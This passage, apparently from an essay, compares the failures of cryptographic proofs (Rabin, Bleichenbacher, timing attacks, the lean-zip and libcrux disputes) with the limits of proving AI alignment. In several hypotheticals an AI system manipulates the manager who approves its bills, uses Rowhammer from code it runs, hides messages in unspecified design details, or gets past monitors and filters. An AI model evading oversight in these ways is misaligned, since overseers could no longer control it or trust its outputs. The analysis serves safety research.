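A valid proof can still protect nobody if it concerns the wrong property or a system that differs from the real one. The Bluetooth proof had the second fault, because it assumed two coordinates where the standard used one. Nobody has measured how often such faults occur. The closest thing to a count is the survey of SNARK systems, in which most of the vulnerabilities were in the statement to be proved. Those statements expressed fairly simple conditions on numbers, whereas an alignment theorem would need a definition of acceptable behaviour and a mathematical model of the world in which the system acts.

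### Defining secure encryption

Cryptographers took many years to define secure encryption, which is a much simpler idea than acceptable behaviour. In their early definitions, they underestimated what an attacker could get other people to do.

Rabin's scheme encrypts a message m as m² modulo n, where n is the product of two secret primes. Rabin proved that breaking the scheme is as hard as factoring n, but Rivest objected that an attacker could get the receiver to do the decrypting. Suppose n is 77. The attacker squares 10 to get 23 modulo 77, then persuades the receiver to decrypt 23. The numbers 10, 32, 45 and 67 all have that square. If the receiver returns 45, the attacker subtracts 10 and gets 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77, so the secret primes are 7 and 11. An answer of 32 would also reveal the primes, but 10 or 67 would not. Rabin's proof uses the same method to factor n, but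 with a codebreaker doing the decrypting instead of the receiver.

In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined semantic security, the property that ElGamal has, for an attacker who never gets anything decrypted. In 1990 Moni Naor and Moti Yung extended the definition to an attacker who can have ciphertexts decrypted before seeing the target ciphertext. A year later Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon let the attacker keep making these requests afterwards, for any ciphertext except the target. Cryptographers now generally expect public-key encryption to meet this last definition.

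Many engineers thought it too cautious to require security against chosen-ciphertext attacks until 1998, when Daniel Bleichenbacher attacked the RSA encryption that web browsers used. His attack needed only the server's error messages, as MIRI notes. Servers reported an error if a decrypted message did not begin with the bytes 0 and 2. An attacker with an intercepted ciphertext could choose a number s and multiply the ciphertext by s^e, where e is the public exponent, so that it decrypted to s times the original message. Whenever the server reported no error, the attacker learned that this product began with 0 and 2, which narrowed down the original message. About a million requests were enough to recover it.

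The RSA standard then adopted OAEP, which was meant to satisfy the stronger definition. In 2001 James Manger pointed out that software could easily reveal which of OAEP's checks a ciphertext had failed. The definition allows for only one kind of rejection. An attacker who can distinguish two kinds can read a message encrypted with a 1,024-bit key after little more than a thousand requests.

### Timing and power use

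Even the strongest of these definitions treats the receiver as a box that only returns answers. A real device also takes time and uses electricity, and attackers can measure both. Paul Kocher published attacks based on timing in 1996 and, with two colleagues, attacks based on power use in 1999.

In the earlier ElGamal example, the receiver raises 8 to the secret power 6, modulo 23. A simple program writes 6 in binary, as 110, and starts with 8 for the first digit. For each later digit it squares the result, and if the digit is 1 it also multiplies by 8. Here it squares 8 to get 18, multiplies by 8 to get 6, and squares again to get 13. If squaring and multiplying use different amounts of power, someone with a probe can see the sequence "square, multiply, square" and work out the secret exponent. The ElGamal proof is still correct, because the adversary in its game cannot measure power use.

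Programmers can write code that performs the same steps whatever the key is. But compilers, which translate code into processor instructions, sometimes reintroduce steps that depend on the key, according to *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). Researchers can instead extend the theorem to cover timing. PQShield's *Formally verifying AVX2 rejection sampling for ML-KEM* describes an implementation of a post-quantum standard, written directly in processor instructions, with a proof that it is correct and resists timing attacks. The implementation runs as fast as unverified code. The timing proof does not cover power use, which would need a theorem based on another model.

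### An attacker that runs on the hardware

An outside attacker has to wait for a device to leak information and get close enough to measure it. An AI system runs on the device, and people act on its outputs, so it can create leaks as well as read them.

Proofs about programs normally assume that memory keeps whatever the program stored there. In 2014 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel showed that a program can change bits it has no permission to change by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows of memory. The next year engineers at Google used this effect, known as Rowhammer, to take control of a Linux computer. A language model does not choose which rows of memory its own calculation reads, but an agent that can write and run programs might be able to choose which rows those programs read.

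Most models also leave out the people who supervise the system. For example, the theorem that the bill-paying system never pays more than £10,000 without a manager's approval treats that approval as an outside input, either yes or no. In practice, the manager decides by reading a request that the system wrote, so the system could persuade the manager to approve a fraudulent bill without violating the theorem. It has more opportunity to do this than a thief who sends one persuasive invoice, because it writes every request and can learn which wording works.

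Designers can narrow these channels. They could make the system choose from sixteen fixed forms instead of writing freely. Each form then carries at most four bits, so 10,000 forms a year carry at most 40,000 bits, about two pages of text. A separate clock could prevent signals through timing by releasing every form exactly one minute after the bill arrives. A bill that usually takes two seconds would then take thirty times as long. The fixed forms have a greater drawback than this delay, because the system can no longer report anything the designers did not foresee, such as a supplier whose bank details look suspicious.

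### The verified compression library

Two disputes from 2026 concern partly verified software. The first is about lean-zip, the AI-written version of zlib mentioned earlier. Its proof that decompression reverses compression covers any data smaller than a gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The researcher removed the theorems and documentation to hide the verification from an AI model, then told the model to look for faults. The model ran the program more than 105 million times on altered files.

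It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems. The program crashed on a 156-byte file whose contents were listed as several exabytes, because it tried to reserve that much memory. The ordinary unzip program checks the listed size first.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime allocates n + 24 bytes. The computer's arithmetic wraps around to zero at 2^64, so if n is 2^64 − 1, the runtime allocates only 23 bytes. The program can then write a much longer file there, overwriting whatever is stored beyond those bytes. Every version of Lean up to then had this bug.

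Verification worked well where the developers had applied it, but they could not justify a claim that the whole program was free of implementation bugs. Lean's type system may also explain part of the clean result, because it rules out many memory errors without any theorem about compression. The theorem itself covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, and attackers send other files. A decompressor could return rubbish for all of those and still satisfy the theorem.

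### The libcrux dispute

The second case is libcrux, a cryptographic library made by Cryspen, which Karthikeyan Bhargavan co-founded. Cryspen advertised the library as formally verified. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) quotes the claim that libcrux offers "the highest level of assurance". The article appeared on 5 February with reports of several vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. In one, a 32-bit counter returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, so the program reused numbers that must never repeat. Such reuse can let an attacker forge messages.

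Bhargavan replied a week later that Cryspen's guarantees cover only the verified modules. He acknowledged that people had found bugs in the library, including one he had written himself, but said that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". He also described an older library, HACL*, with 245,000 lines of verified source code. In nine years, its developers found errors in the specifications twice. More often, users found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C code that accompany it.

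Symbolic Software then examined the verified part. Its *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code*, which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", reports two errors in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on keys, and one false lemma. One step of ML-KEM expands a small number x to a larger one by multiplying by 3,329, dividing by a power of 2 and rounding. When the divisor is 16, the specification turned 1 into 312 instead of 208, and 0 into 104 instead of 0. According to the false lemma, numbers as large as 4,095 fit into a single bit.

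The running code gave the correct answers, so a proof that it matched the specification should have failed. No one noticed, because the build system accepted the proofs for these modules without checking them, and a status page listed the modules as verified. Cryspen's claim to have proved them correct was therefore wrong. Bhargavan's statement about the code still holds if it means the instructions that users run. *Cross checking post quantum KEM part 2*, an outside comparison, supports the statement by mentioning about ten million runs of libcrux's ML-KEM with no disagreement between implementations.

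*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) counts thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. Nadim Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, so this is one party's count. One of the nine made messages in the Signal app fail to decrypt. In two others, the code for checking ML-DSA signatures departed from the standard, and Cryspen fixed them in March, according to Symbolic Software (2026). Kobeissi found the same kinds of failure in Amazon's verified library, but thought Amazon managed them better by running its proofs and documenting their limits. By April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) counted sixteen vulnerabilities across six projects and also examined Cryspen's verification tools.

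The two sides also disagree about how Cryspen behaved. Symbolic Software complains that the company blocked its account and rejected its fixes, then adopted them days later. Cryspen's advisory of 12 February, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the problems. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, which strongly favours Kobeissi, quotes Bhargavan later admitting that "we did not do great with these advisories".

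Anyone could settle the technical questions by comparing the specification with a published standard. No such standard exists for a well-behaved AI system.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most developed plan for writing one is in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro. The plan has three parts: a world model, which describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the effects people will accept; and a verifier, which checks each proposed action against both. The AI system can take only actions that pass this check.

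Andrew Dickson, a critic of the plan, argues that the proofs would be about the model, not the world. Engineers used a formal tool to check the computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. The check ruled out design errors in the onboard software, but not a faulty transistor or a bad landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only a fifth of the risk.

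Dickson thinks the most serious dangers are also the hardest to model. One of the plan's examples is a machine that makes DNA only after a proof that the risk of harm is low enough. In 2022 a leading simulation covered twenty minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need accurate data about the body being modeled. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says the plan asks for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

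Nora Ammann, one of the co-authors, answers Dickson in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She accepts that no model is a perfect copy of the world, but says it only has to avoid underestimating the danger. Suppose an AI system controls the heater for a tank that is at 40 degrees, and the specification forbids temperatures above 50. Engineers know the heater adds at most 3 degrees every ten minutes, so the verifier can approve thirty minutes of heating, which takes the tank to 49 degrees at most, but must refuse forty, which could take it to 52. The model doesn't need to predict the actual temperature. Martinez Suñe adds that the plan doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero, since a specification can limit the probability of harm.

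Ammann and Martinez Suñe are right that a guarantee does not require exact prediction, but a safe limit is useful only if it is reasonably close to the truth. Suppose a reply from an AI system has a 0.1% chance of seriously misleading its reader, and the specification allows 1%. If the verifier can establish only that the chance is below 40%, even with the best available model, it must reject the reply and probably almost every other one. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reader asks how anyone could produce such a limit for human psychology. Engineers routinely use safe limits for heaters and aircraft, so another commenter goes too far in calling the idea that useful limits are feasible "risible". But nobody has produced one for the effect of an argument on a person's mind.

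Ammann's second line of defence is to monitor the system while it runs. If the measurements depart from the model, a simpler and more cautious controller takes over. With this fallback, the verifier only has to show, a couple of steps ahead, that the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety. Monitoring complements the guarantee because the guarantee depends on the model and monitoring tests the model. The commenter approves of monitoring but thinks it pointless for anyone who believes in the guarantee. A monitor checks only what its designers chose to measure, however, and the cautious controller can correct some problems, such as an overheating tank, but cannot undo others, such as a leaked secret.

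A hostile system could also hide messages in details of a design that the specification leaves open. One supporter of the plan suggested training the system to avoid needless complexity, and hoped to fund an experiment to test this by the end of 2025. A critic replied that omissions can also mislead people, and that the same training would remove helpful details nobody had thought to ask for. The supporter conceded that the most likely failure is a system that does nothing. He thought some valuable uses would remain, such as robots that install solar panels without hurting animals and talk to people only from a fixed script.

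The advocates who now prefer to verify ordinary software have a narrower aim. They treat proofs as one of several layers of protection, and would let a powerful system act only through code that it can prove meets its overseers' specification. This avoids having to model human biology, but a program that meets its specification can still send ordinary requests to someone else's database and trigger an unknown bug there. To rule that out, the proof would have to cover every system the program might reach.

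### A security game for AI systems

In 2026 a group of cryptographers and security researchers tried to give AI systems a security game like the one for ElGamal. The adversary's permitted powers can include reading the model's weights, altering its training data and adding text to its input. A rule φ decides whether a reply is acceptable given the prompt and its context, and the adversary wins if it gets an unacceptable one. If the system gives acceptable replies with probability at least p when nobody is attacking it, then

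advantage = Pr[unacceptable reply] − (1 − p)

A system with p = 95% can therefore fail 5% of the time under attack and still count as perfectly secure. The definition sensibly measures how much an attack adds to the failure rate, but it is little help in judging whether the system is safe.

The researchers also prove that developers can combine two systems, one that writes replies and one that rejects harmful ones, and get a system that is secure under both rules. Cryptographers use results of this kind to build large protocols from small ones. But the researchers accept that nobody can write φ as a program, so people may disagree about who won this game, whereas in the ElGamal game anyone can check whether the adversary guessed the coin.

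The game also places the adversary outside the model. The researchers define security as protection against malicious people "other than the model itself", and treat the model's own faults as a separate matter of safety. When they apply their theory to agents, the system that writes an agent's code must cooperate by making the code easy to check. An earlier result by other researchers describes a writer that hides signals no filter can detect. The 2026 group answers that such a writer would not meet their requirement to behave well when there is no attacker. That answer is consistent, but it means the theorem assumes the property an alignment proof is supposed to establish.

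### Why definitions matter more for alignment

Wrong definitions and incomplete models probably undermine alignment proofs more often than cryptographic ones. Cryptographers corrected their definition of encryption in public and then reused it for thousands of schemes. A definition of acceptable behaviour for a system that pays bills would be little help with a system that teaches children. Each new job would need new definitions, which nobody would have had time to attack.

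Developers who use one written rule for both the training and the theorem, as with the system that splits its bills, also lose a check that could have caught the libcrux errors. The libcrux code was written separately from the document that stated what it should do, so trying to prove that they matched would have exposed a mistake in either.

To illustrate the effect on P(G), the chance that a gap exists, take some invented numbers. Suppose 20% of proofs in each field have a gap in the reasoning, assumptions or code, and the definition or the model is wrong in 10% of cryptographic proofs and 80% of alignment proofs. If these faults are independent, P(G) is 28% for cryptography and 84% for alignment. Eliminating every fault of the first kind would lower P(G) to 10% for cryptography but only to 80% for alignment. Better proof checkers would therefore reduce P(G) much less for alignment than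 one might expect from the history of cryptographic errors.

Developers can lower the 80% by proving something narrower, such as that nobody can alter a system's activity log. The record of cryptographic proofs is a reasonable guide to theorems like that, but a system can satisfy them without being aligned.
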